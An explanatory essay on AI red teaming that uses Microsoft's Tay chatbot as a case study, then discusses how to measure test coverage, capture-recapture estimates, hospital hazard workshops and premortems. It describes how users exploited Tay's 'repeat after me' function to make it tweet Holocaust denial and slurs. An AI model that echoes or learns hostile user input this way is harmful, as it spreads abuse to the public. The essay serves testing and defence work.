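# Do premortems and testers with inside knowledge of adversaries improve AI red teaming?

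## What is the claim, and what does the Tay chatbot case show?

AI red teaming is the practice of probing an AI system, as an adversary or a careless user would, to find its failures before they do harm. A tester may try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, or paste in strange inputs until it reveals another customer's data. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. Security staff still call the defenders the blue team. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending mock attackers against classified computer systems. Meta and Anthropic had published red-teaming exercises on their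 own chatbots by 2022, but few people in AI knew of the method when ChatGPT appeared that November. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

AI red teamers vary widely in background. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on human testers. Some organisers stated no requirement for taking part, some used crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online), and others brought in licensed professionals or security practitioners. A generic red team has testers with general skill, or just spare time, but no special knowledge of a particular adversarial group. Even a very able tester can be generic in this sense. For example, a security engineer who has broken into dozens of corporate networks but has never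 read a troll forum is a generic tester if the threat comes from troll forums.

Domain-adversary expertise is knowledge of how a real hostile group thinks, talks and coordinates, gained by belonging to the group or studying it at length. It differs from subject expertise. A doctor who tests a medical chatbot knows medicine but may know nothing about the people who would misuse the chatbot. In the related cybersecurity practice of adversary emulation, testers copy the recorded tactics of specific attackers. An insider can add knowledge that is rarely written down, such as which stunts earn status in the group and how quickly a successful one spreads.

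Three kinds of people could have inside knowledge of a hostile group. A current member knows its latest habits, but may leak the test's findings or withhold the best trick. A former member has less reason to do either, though the group may have changed since they left. A long-term researcher can compare many members over several years, but mostly sees their public behavior. Caroline Sinders, a designer who studies online harassment, is one such researcher. She told the magazine Autostraddle that she found Gamergate, a harassment campaign that targeted women in video games, ethnographically fascinating, as a group whose interactions one could watch.

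Domain-adversary expertise concerns harms that somebody else intends to inflict, so it differs from demographic diversity, which helps a test panel notice harms that its own members would suffer. A panel balanced by age, sex and ethnicity may include nobody who has spent time on a troll board, and the regulars of such a board may all be young men from one country. In the case that people most often cite for this expertise, the company had tested its product on diverse groups.

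### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its developers built it from anonymised public data and from material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), and gave it the voice of a 19-year-old girl. They expected it to improve by talking to people. It ran for about 16 hours and sent more than 96,000 tweets. Some denied the Holocaust or used offensive terms for a well-known game developer, Ingram (2016) reported the next day.

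The main first-hand account is Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), an apology that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published on 25 March. Lee wrote that the success of XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot in China with some 40 million users, had led the company to wonder whether a similar one would do as well in a very different culture. While developing Tay, Microsoft added a lot of filtering and ran extensive studies with diverse user groups. It also stress-tested the bot under a variety of conditions, specifically to make conversation with it a positive experience. Once the developers felt comfortable with how people were using Tay, they opened it to the much larger public on Twitter.

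Lee wrote that within 24 hours "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and it took full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility. Lee promised to bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter while testing it, and Tay began to tweet about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

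Tay was a deployment failure, meaning harmful or unintended behaviour that occurs once real users have the system, and it happened despite a fair amount of testing. The stated aim of the stress tests may matter more than their number. A tester asked to make conversations pleasant has little reason to try to make the bot praise Hitler. Feffer and colleagues simulated 22,500 automated attacks on five language models to measure how much such instructions can affect results. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a harmful output by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change in the model under attack. The attackers were also language models, so the effects may differ in size for human testers. Lee did not describe what Microsoft had asked its testers to do.

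### What remains uncertain about the attack

Lee named neither the attackers nor the flaw. At the time, BBC's *Tay* and The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) both noted that Microsoft had not explained the vulnerability. The link to 4chan, an anonymous message board, comes from the press. A Washington Post article, copied in the AI Incident Database, attributed what Tay learned partly to trolls on /pol/, the site's politics board.

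It is also unclear whether they coordinated, since many people can independently have the same idea about a new corporate chatbot on the same afternoon. Walker (2016), in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, thought some of them might have worked together, but argued that outsiders constantly mistake a subculture's spontaneous activity for an organised plot.

How Tay came to post abuse matters more for red teaming, and the accounts conflict. Tay had a function that made it repeat any text a user typed after the words "repeat after me". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) concluded from a search of the bot's tweets that many of the nastiest were copies of this sort. Others came unprompted. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism".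 Walker likewise held that Tay drew on racist remarks when it answered other people. The strongest claim that Tay learned from its users appears in PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to that entry, attackers used the repeat function to skew Tay's data, after which the bot produced abuse in conversations with innocent users.

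That last step is hard to establish from outside Microsoft. An offensive reply that nobody dictated could have come from what users typed that day, from the text Microsoft used to build the bot, or from a clumsy joining of unrelated phrases. MIT Technology Review (2016) doubted that "learning" was the right word for recording, slicing and reassembling strings of words. Only Microsoft's logs could show how much of the output had each cause.

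The two explanations call for different tests. One tester could have found the repeat function in a few minutes, and an ordinary review of the bot's features before release should have listed it. If Tay instead picked up abuse from thousands of users over several hours, even an inventive small panel might not have seen the effect in a short session.

### Would someone who knew 4chan have caught it?

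People usually infer from Tay that Microsoft lacked staff who understood troll communities, and that one such person would have prevented the failure. There is some truth to this. A regular of /pol/ could have told the team that a crowd would arrive within hours, looking for amusement and hoping to get screenshots of the bot saying something unforgivable. They could also have explained why millions of friendly conversations in China were a poor guide to Twitter. If Walker was right about the lack of coordination, an insider might also have corrected Microsoft's view of the threat, since a company watching for an organised plot can miss a crowd of individuals acting for fun.

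But much of this knowledge was already public. NDTV recalled Bot or Not?, a 2014 game whose chatbot also learned from its conversations, and which went wrong after it became popular on Reddit. Ingram pointed to pranksters who had got a Coca-Cola bot to tweet lines from *Mein Kampf*. More general warnings were even older. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) quotes the three computer ethicists' own papers from 2008 and 2011, which argued that developers of learning software cannot plead ignorance of what it will later do, and that artificial agents ought to be "boringly predictable". The ethicists had reached this view by thinking about software that changes after release, without any special knowledge of trolls.

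It didn't take an insider to identify the remedies either. MIT Technology Review named the obvious ones: a list of terms to avoid, a bar on learning from a single user, a bar on public statements based on newly learned material, or a human moderator. Miller and colleagues think a professional team owed the public at least human monitoring for the first 24 hours. They believe this would have kept the offensive tweets out of sight and left the attackers unsure whether they had succeeded.

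An insider's knowledge of 4chan's users also wouldn't have covered the repeat function in Microsoft's software, which may have been what made Tay fail. A troll would have had to find it by trial and error, and any tester told to embarrass the bot could have found it the same way.

Sinders comes closest to providing a test. She worked on chatbots, had studied online harassment, and published a critique, *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (Sinders, 2016), the day after the launch. She blamed the lack of prepared replies to words such as "rape", the choice of a platform with a long record of harassment, and a design in which a flood of racist questions trains a bot to be more racist. She did not mention the repeat function. An expert on hostile groups therefore described the type of failure very well but missed the specific flaw that reporters were then finding in the tweets. This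 is weak evidence because Sinders had not had an hour alone with the system before release and already knew the outcome when she wrote.

The same is true of every critic who wrote that week. People tend to overrate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, and nobody has produced a memo from before 23 March in which a 4chan regular warned Microsoft about Tay. No second team with an insider tested the same bot, and nobody writes post-mortems of bots that companies released without insiders and that came to no harm. Estimating what insiders add would require systems tested with and without them, including some that failed and some that did not, but Tay is a single system that failed, apparently without an insider on the team.

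Preventing the failure would also have taken several steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an insider had a 70 percent chance of finding the flaw and a 70 percent chance of then persuading the managers, and that the engineers had a 70 percent chance of fixing it in time. The chance of preventing the failure would be about 34 percent. Miller and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the developers already knew about the vulnerability before release. If they did, the tester would have been irrelevant.

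### What would have to be true

The broader proposal is that AI red teams should also use structured ways of imagining failure and include people who know real adversaries. The Tay case makes this plausible but cannot prove it. The proposal contains three claims, and evidence can support one while contradicting another.

One claim is that structured methods for anticipating failures help people find more real failures than they would find unaided in the same time. These methods include hazard workshops, formal procedures for collecting experts' judgements, and the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. A failure counts as real if testing or use later confirms it. A workshop can list many worries that never come to pass, so a longer list is little evidence that the method works until somebody checks it against confirmed failures.

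Another is that insiders find different failures from those a generic team finds. Suppose generic testers report 40 failures and insiders report 30. If 28 of the insiders' failures are already on the generic list, the insiders have added two. If only ten are, they have added 20 and were worth hiring, despite finding fewer in total. A useful comparison therefore looks at the overlap between the lists and ultimately at coverage, the share of a system's failure modes that testing has found, although coverage is difficult to measure. Knowledge of how people treat each other may not carry over well to how they treat machines. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people involved in red teaming in China, one of whom had worked with psychologists on a therapy chatbot. The psychologists' questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied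 when they received them from an AI. Similarly, someone who knows how trolls treat human targets could misjudge how they will treat a bot.

The remaining claim is that the findings change what the company deploys. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless somebody tracks each problem, ranks it, fixes it and checks the fix. Interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that this can easily fail. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after the software was complete, when a serious finding means expensive rework. One had helped to break into the back end of a weather-prediction product through a flaw that the defenders could not repair, and furious managers ordered the team to stop. Another interviewee's company recruits aggressive users and places them among its professional testers, which is close to what advocates of insiders recommend. Even there,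 on the fifth day of one test, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and all of them worked in one country, so their accounts show that such things happen but not how often.

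## How can a team tell what share of a system's failures it has found?

A red team that reports 60 failures may have found nearly everything wrong with a chatbot or only a small part of it. Coverage, the share of failure modes found, distinguishes the two cases. A team can count every failure mode equally or weight each by severity, so that missing a route to a poison recipe lowers coverage more than missing a rude joke. Either way, the total includes failures that nobody has seen yet, so teams tend to report figures that are easier to obtain.

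A team also has to decide what counts as one failure. Suppose a chatbot drops its rules whenever a user asks it to play a villain, and then produces both slurs and bomb-making advice. A tester could log this as one failure, as two, or as 500 if 500 wordings of the request work. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on security testing with a limited budget, starts from a fixed list of distinct outcomes, each with a weight. Each outcome has some chance of being found by at least one test attempt, and coverage is the weighted average of those chances. This differs from the chance of finding any problem at all, which soon approaches 100 percent for a system with many flaws.

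### Attack success rates, counts and clean results

Red teamers most often report the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that produce a harmful output. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes it as a standard metric throughout the literature. Because the rate is a share of attempts, it cannot show how many failure modes remain. A tester who repeats one reliable trick 1,000 times can score 100 percent after finding a single failure mode, while a tester who tries 1,000 different ideas and succeeds with 30, each through a different flaw, scores 3 percent after finding 30 failure modes.

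*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models repeatedly attacked the same vulnerable computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in fully in 85 percent of its runs, but it attacked the web service first and never reused stolen passwords elsewhere, so it could miss attacks that cross from one service to another. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in only 56 percent of runs but took 98 different paths in 100 attempts, which made it the better choice for a company that wants to know every way in.

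Success rates are often hard to compare, even for deciding which of two systems is safer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that both rates must estimate comparable things, and that studies must clearly define the attacks of interest and what counts as success. Studies often break this rule. One may try each harmful request once, while another tries it many times and keeps the most promising answer. If each try has a 1 percent chance of working, the first study will report about 1 percent. With 50 tries per request, the second could report nearly 40 percent for the same attack on the same system.

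Counting findings is also problematic because the number rises with the hours spent and with how finely testers divide what they see. Some researchers count categories instead. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a "Coverage Score", the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the attacks triggered a failure. A team can get the highest score by finding one failure in each category, even if a hundred others remain in each. The score does show when a team has ignored a whole category.

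A test that finds no harm is good evidence against common harms but poor evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a system misbehaves on 1 percent of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no harm below 5 percent. If it misbehaves on one in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520, the size of a well-known set called AdvBench, would find no harm about 59 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent. It also concerns how often harm occurs rather than the number of failure modes, so a system could pass while dozens of rare ones remain.

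A team can measure coverage most directly by taking failures that others have already confirmed and counting how many its testers find without being told. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) does this for software, comparing AI agents with random test generation on a pool of known bugs that neither had supplied. The random tests found many bugs early and then levelled off, while the agents kept finding more and reached 84 percent after 20 inputs, so a short trial would have made the random tests look better than they were. The paper also uses a second pool, made up of the compared methods' own confirmed findings. This pool cannot include a bug that every method missed, so coverage measured against it is too high.

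### How coverage grows with the number of testers

A simple model shows why numbers help, and when they stop helping. Suppose each of n testers, working independently, has the same chance p of finding a certain failure. Each misses it with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one finds it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each tester has a 5 percent chance of finding a failure, 20 testers together have a 64 percent chance of finding it. For a harder failure that each tester has a 1 percent chance of finding, 20 testers together have only an 18 percent chance, and it would take about 102 testers to reach 64 percent.

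If all the testers share a blind spot, p is zero for each of them, and the team has no chance of finding a failure there, whether the company hires 20 people or 2,000. For example, 20 English-speaking testers who know no Burmese will not find a failure that appears only in Burmese. This is the main argument for considering the mix of people on a team as well as its size.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows that when some failures are harder to find than others, using the average chance of finding them always makes repeated testing look better than it is. Suppose each tester has a 10 percent chance of finding each failure in one half of a system's list and no chance of finding any in the other half. The average chance is 5 percent, which would imply that 20 testers find 64 percent of the failures. They would actually find about 88 percent of the first half and none of the second, or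 44 percent overall.

The model also requires that testers work independently. If all 20 have read the same guide to breaking chatbots and try the same tricks in the same order, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where they always do, 20 testers have the same 5 percent chance of finding the failure as one.

Over a longer campaign, p itself may fall as attention drifts or the remaining failures get harder to find. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical study of defenders and the attackers who respond to them, shows that defenders can still find and repair a failure eventually if their chances of finding it over all rounds add up to enough. Suppose the chance is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The probability that the failure survives n rounds is then 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards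 zero. If the chances fall faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the failure has a 50 percent chance of never being found. Extra rounds may therefore add little if the search is becoming less effective. The paper treats automated tests, human red teams and incidents after release as separate sources of discovery, each with its own blind spots.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

In practice nobody knows p or has a list of all the failures. Capture-recapture estimates the total from the overlap between two searches. For example, a biologist catches 100 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go, then later catches 50 and finds that ten are marked. The first catch apparently included about a fifth of the frogs, so the pond holds roughly 500.

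Geer (2015) describes how Vander Wiel and Votta applied the idea to software design at Bell Labs in 1993, with design flaws in place of frogs. The lab had previously given reviewers a minimum and maximum number of faults to find on each page. Such a quota controls how many faults people report but does not measure how many remain.

If the first search finds n1 failures, the second finds n2, and m appear on both lists, the simple estimate of the total is n1 × n2 / m. D. G. Chapman's version from 1951 behaves better when the overlap is small, and it still works when there is none:

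N = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

In the earlier example, generic testers report 40 failures and insiders report 30. If 28 failures are on both lists, the formula gives a total of about 43, of which the two groups have found 42. If only ten are on both, the estimated total is about 115. The groups have found 60 of these, so nearly half have not been found.

The formula makes four assumptions: the searches are independent, each search is equally likely to find any of the failures, whoever compares the lists can recognise when two reports describe the same failure, and the system stays the same between searches. If an assumption is false, a team can usually work out whether the estimate will be too high or too low.

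| What goes wrong | Estimated total | Apparent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The teams share tips, training or a plan of the system | Too low | Too high |
| The teams divide the work or have different specialities | Too high | Too low |
| Some failures are easy for both teams and others hard for both | Too low | Too high |
| The person matching the lists overlooks true matches | Too high | Too low |
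| The person matching the lists treats different failures as one | Too low | Too high |

This makes the method hard to use for judging insiders, because a company hires former trolls to look where its engineers do not. The two searches are then not independent, so they will find few of the same failures, and the formula will overestimate how many remain. The new failures are still good evidence that the insiders were useful, but two panels searching separately, each with some engineers and some former trolls, would give a better estimate of coverage.

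The estimate excludes failures that neither team could find. A list of imagined failures may also include some that could never happen. Two teams are unlikely to imagine the same impossible failure, so these items reduce the share of items that the lists have in common and inflate the estimated total.

An alternative called Good-Turing estimation needs only one set of reports. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses it to estimate how many distinct meanings a language model's answers contain. The formula is one minus the share of items seen only once. If 30 of 200 bug reports describe a failure that nobody else has reported, the result is 85 percent, so about 15 percent of further reports from the same testers would reveal something new. The testers may still have found fewer than 85 percent of the failure modes, because the remaining ones could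 be numerous and individually rare.

### Two workshops at one clinic

Safety engineers have long run structured exercises in which people imagine how a process could fail, as in a premortem. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) tested two of these exercises on the same north London service and estimated what both had missed. The service looked after patients taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots and requires regular blood tests.

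One group used the Structured What If Technique, or SWIFT. The facilitators went through a diagram of the clinic's work and asked at each step what would happen if something went wrong, such as the list of patients going missing. The other group used Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, or HFMEA. Its members listed the ways each step could fail, scored each failure from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity, and decided which ones deserved further analysis. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both groups worked on the same day from the same diagram, with the same facilitators.

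The SWIFT group listed 61 risks and the HFMEA group 72. Two researchers then had difficulty matching the lists. Their first independent judgements agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so they added a category for partial matches. In one partial match, one group had written that staff might be unaware of a patient's transport needs, while the other had written more broadly about special requirements. Of the SWIFT risks, 17 had a full match on the HFMEA list and 11 had a partial one. Of the HFMEA risks, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list and 14 had a partial one. The numbers differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other had left whole.

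Counting each partial match as half gives an overlap of 22.5 from one side and 23 from the other, or 22.75 on average. Chapman's formula then gives an estimated total of 62 × 73 / 23.75 − 1, or about 190 risks. The groups together had found about 110 of these, or 58 percent.

That figure is uncertain. Sampling error alone, by the usual formula, puts the total anywhere between about 140 and 240. The treatment of partial matches matters just as much. If only full matches count, the estimated total rises to about 258 and coverage falls to 45 percent, while if partial matches count as full ones, the total drops to 150 and coverage rises to 69 percent. The overlap also varied greatly from step to step. Four of the five risks that each group listed for the blood test had a full match in the other list, but none of the risks in scheduling appointments did. This variation has little effect on the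 total, since separate estimates for the seven steps add up to about 197.

The groups agreed even less about the most serious risks. Of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated highest, five only partly matched a risk on the SWIFT list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match. The SWIFT group picked three risks as especially important, and the HFMEA group listed two of them but rated neither highly. Nine of the ten participants nevertheless said that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards in patient care, so a team's confidence is evidently a poor guide to how much it has found.

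### What the clinic's diagram left out

The estimate of 190 is probably too low because the workshops largely missed problems outside the work that the clinic controlled, and the formula cannot correct for that. Staff interviews, observation and investigations of past incidents had identified communication with other services, especially family doctors, as one of the clinic's main problems, but participants in both workshops said little about it. Their diagram covered only the clinic's own work, so they never got to the transfer of patients between organisations, where the earlier investigations had found the most serious risks.

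Neither group mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling, although the clinic takes blood. The HFMEA group raised the general issue of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it did not fit the structure of the exercise.

All the testers share these blind spots, so 20 testers would miss them as easily as one. Another ten workshops with the same diagram would probably have increased the overlap and made the search look nearly complete, even though the family doctors were still missing from the list. Potts and colleagues recommend that teams write down whatever seems out of scope and review it regularly to see whether the scope should change. They also advise checking the scope against past incidents. That advice takes little effort to follow, and in this clinic it would have brought the largest known gap into scope.

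The study can't show which method is better. The HFMEA workshop lasted six hours, including lunch, and the SWIFT workshop lasted two. Only one group tried each method, and the groups had different members. The longer list could reflect the method, the extra hours or one unusually observant participant. Using the same facilitators may have made the results more alike, which makes the small overlap more striking.

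### Would the same method give the same list twice?

One way to separate the effect of the people from the effect of the method is to have two groups use the same method. Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, recruited two groups of seven people from two London hospitals to analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. HFMEA derives from FMEA, a more general technique. Each group held four 90-minute meetings and listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists.

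About a third of each list matched, much as in the warfarin clinic, even though both groups had followed the same procedure. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 143, of which the groups had found 83, or 58 percent again. The exact agreement is a coincidence, but the similar overlap suggests that the choice of participants accounts for much of the difference between lists. The groups' diagrams suggest the same, since the group with a laboratory manager gave laboratory analysis its own step and the group with four pharmacists included a pharmacy review twice.

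Their priorities differed even more. FMEA teams score each failure for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the scores into a "risk priority number". For a dose given at the wrong time, one group's number was 100 and the other's was 576. No failure appeared in both groups' top five.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, then compared the lists with 22 relevant incident reports that hospital staff had filed about the two antibiotics over three years. The groups had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of the reports, or 59 percent. Seven of the other nine concerned omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which neither group had listed. A senior doctor who read the results noticed that nobody had mentioned checking for allergies. The sample is small and staff do not report every incident, but comparing the lists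 with real failures is a more demanding test than comparing them with each other.

Shebl and colleagues also object to multiplying the scores. The scores are only rankings, so an 8 for severity isn't twice as bad as a 4. A minor, frequent failure (3 × 8 × 8) can get the same number as a severe, uncommon one (8 × 3 × 8), since both make 192. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, found that the procedure for combining team members' scores can change the order in which failures are ranked. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and therapists gave significantly different detectability scores to 44 percent of the failures. This is a problem for severity-weighted coverage, which depends on the quality of its weights. A red team that reports it should also report the unweighted figure, and check whether the result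 changes much when somebody else assigns the weights.

*Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021) provides contrary evidence. Two teams of hospital pharmacists in Colombo examined how their department dispensed medicines and listed 48 and 42 failures. Of these 90 entries, 69 had a counterpart on the other list. If that means about 34.5 matching pairs, the estimated total is 58 failures, of which the teams together had found 95 percent.

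Anjalee and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the method is reliable, which it may be for a narrow and familiar task. But everyone involved was a pharmacist in the same department, the same researcher led all the meetings, and the participants had attended the same workshop on medication safety five months earlier. People with so much in common will notice and miss the same things, so the formula can give a high coverage estimate even when they have missed a lot. Patients or nurses might have produced a rather different list. Without a third search by outsiders, 95 percent is best read as an upper limit.

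### How far these methods have reached AI

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe SWIFT and FMEA as established ways to identify risks, but find that developers and researchers have made only limited use of such techniques on the most advanced AI systems. This is partly because engineers designed the techniques for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour. The warfarin clinic's work fitted on a diagram with seven main steps, but no diagram can list every step for a general-purpose chatbot, which may write a poem, then debug software, then advise somebody on their divorce.

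A team can also miss failures by defining the system too narrowly. According to Ziosi and colleagues, many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, such as helping with biological weapons, and pay less systematic attention to how people get access to it and what it is connected to. A diagram of Tay that covered only Microsoft's software would have left out the users on Twitter, just as the clinic's diagram left out the family doctors. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC* that designers often assume a smaller set of behaviours than the real system can produce. They describe red teaming as probing for known failure modes, and hold that safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, software and organisations.

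Checklists can reduce oversights. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, compiled a long catalogue of risks for this purpose but warn readers not to treat it as complete. Two teams that work from the same checklist will find more of the same failures, which raises their estimated coverage even if neither has looked beyond the list. Databases of past AI incidents could supply an independent pool of known failures, but Ziosi and colleagues note that many depend on voluntary reports and may favour events that attracted publicity.

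Time is the other obstacle. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate that a typical hospital FMEA takes 96 hours of staff time: eight people in eight meetings of an hour and a half. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in hospital care for children and adolescents proposed 19 FMEAs over six months and completed eight. They abandoned seven because the participants had no time.

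Capture-recapture adds little to these costs if a company is already paying for a red team. The company would randomly split its testers into two panels, keep them apart, and give both the same version of the system. It would decide in advance what counts as one failure, then have someone who doesn't know which panel wrote which report match the findings. Publishing the result under both strict and lenient matching would show readers how much it depends on that person's judgement. To look for blind spots the panels share, the company would also need a search with a different starting point, such as user complaints or a group that has never seen the test plan.

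## Does imagining that a plan has already failed reveal more of its risks?

A premortem takes about an hour and needs little more than paper and the people who know the plan, so it costs far less than the hospital workshops. Gary Klein, an American research psychologist, described the exercise in a book in 2003 and brought it to a wide business audience four years later. As Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets it out, a typical session has five steps:

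1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep quiet about for fear of being impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
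5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

The 2003 version is more theatrical. In *The Pre-Mortem*, which adapts it for the US National Weather Service, the leader claims to look into a crystal ball and see a total, embarrassing disaster, so bad that the team members no longer speak to each other. The ball does not show the cause, so the team has to suggest one.

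A company could do the same with a chatbot. It would ask its staff to imagine that six months have passed and the company has had to withdraw the chatbot, and then to explain why, rather than asking them what might go wrong. Psychologists use the term "prospective hindsight" for explaining a future event as if it had already happened.

### How it might help

If a manager asks what might go wrong, people can reply that probably nothing will, or spend the meeting arguing about how likely each problem is. Unlike other ways of looking for risks, a premortem starts with the leader declaring that the plan has failed, so people can only discuss the cause.

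A premortem also gives people permission to disagree, because the leader has asked them to point out flaws. Klein thinks that many projects fail because people who have doubts are reluctant to voice them during planning. He describes a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. One team member, who had sat silently through a long opening meeting, pointed out during the premortem that one of the algorithms wouldn't easily fit on some of the laptops in the field, where it would take hours to run. It turned out that the developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

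In this story, somebody in the room already knew the problem and its solution. The premortem was useful for bringing them out, but the team did not discover anything by imagining the failure. Similarly, if one of Microsoft's developers knew that Tay would repeat anything a user typed, a premortem would have been a good opportunity to say so, but it would not have taught the team how 4chan's users behave if nobody on it already knew.

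Writing privately may help for other reasons. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes two well-known problems with free-form brainstorming: people have to wait while others speak, and they hold back ideas for fear of being judged. Private writing reduces both problems. It also keeps the lists more independent, since nobody has heard the project manager's theory before writing down their own.

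A team could have its members write alone, or invite criticism, without imagining that the plan had failed. An experiment that compares a full premortem with an ordinary meeting therefore cannot show which part of the premortem made the difference.

### How more reasons became more accurate reasons

Klein's article cites only one paper, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, it found that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". If this held for red teams, they would find nearly a third more of the true causes of failure with almost no extra effort.

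*The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence, points out that the 30 percent increase was in the number of reasons people gave. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so their paper did not show that they were correct. The word "correctly" first appears in Klein's summary.

Other writers have repeated the error, and some have made it worse. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) recommends premortems to designers of machine-learning systems because they can raise "the ability to identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%". In 2026, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of help for smokers at community clinics, credited the same research with improving "the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". The original figure came from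 a count of explanations, not a measure of how well people predict the future. Practitioners with experience in US defence were more careful in an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, writing only that people generally find it easier to think of plausible reasons for an event if they imagine that it has already happened.

The 1989 result doesn't show whether the extra reasons a premortem produces are real risks. Suppose a team would normally list ten reasons why a chatbot might fail, four of which would turn out to be real, and a premortem raises the list to 13. If the three extra reasons are as good as the others, the team finds about one more real failure. If all three are wrong, it finds no more real failures and has three more false leads to check.

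Even if the extra reasons are good, a 30 percent gain for each person may help a team less. Suppose each of five people has a 20 percent chance of listing a risk, and the premortem raises that to 26 percent. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them lists it rises from 67 to 78 percent, a relative gain of only 16 percent, because the five would often have found it anyway. For a harder risk, where each person's chance rises from 2 to 2.6 percent, the team's chance rises from 9.6 to 12.3 percent. The relative gain is then nearly the full 30 percent, but the team will still usually miss the risk.

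The extra reasons seem to come from treating the event as certain rather than from placing it in the past. *The premortem* describes a comparison in which some people imagined that an event had certainly occurred, while others considered that it might. If certainty is what matters, a leader could get much the same benefit by telling a team that the chatbot is bound to fail next spring, and a premortem that allows people to question whether the plan has really failed would lose that benefit.

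### What a premortem does to confidence

Most later experiments have measured people's confidence in a plan, which is easy to ask about and matters to managers. The best known is Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. According to *The premortem*, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic under five conditions. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, or only cons. Imagining that the plan had already failed reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list.

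The group that listed cons was also looking for faults, so if the premortem worked only by turning people's attention to what is wrong with a plan, the two methods should have had similar effects. Veinott and colleagues attribute the premortem's effect to both the focus on failure and the certainty that it has happened.

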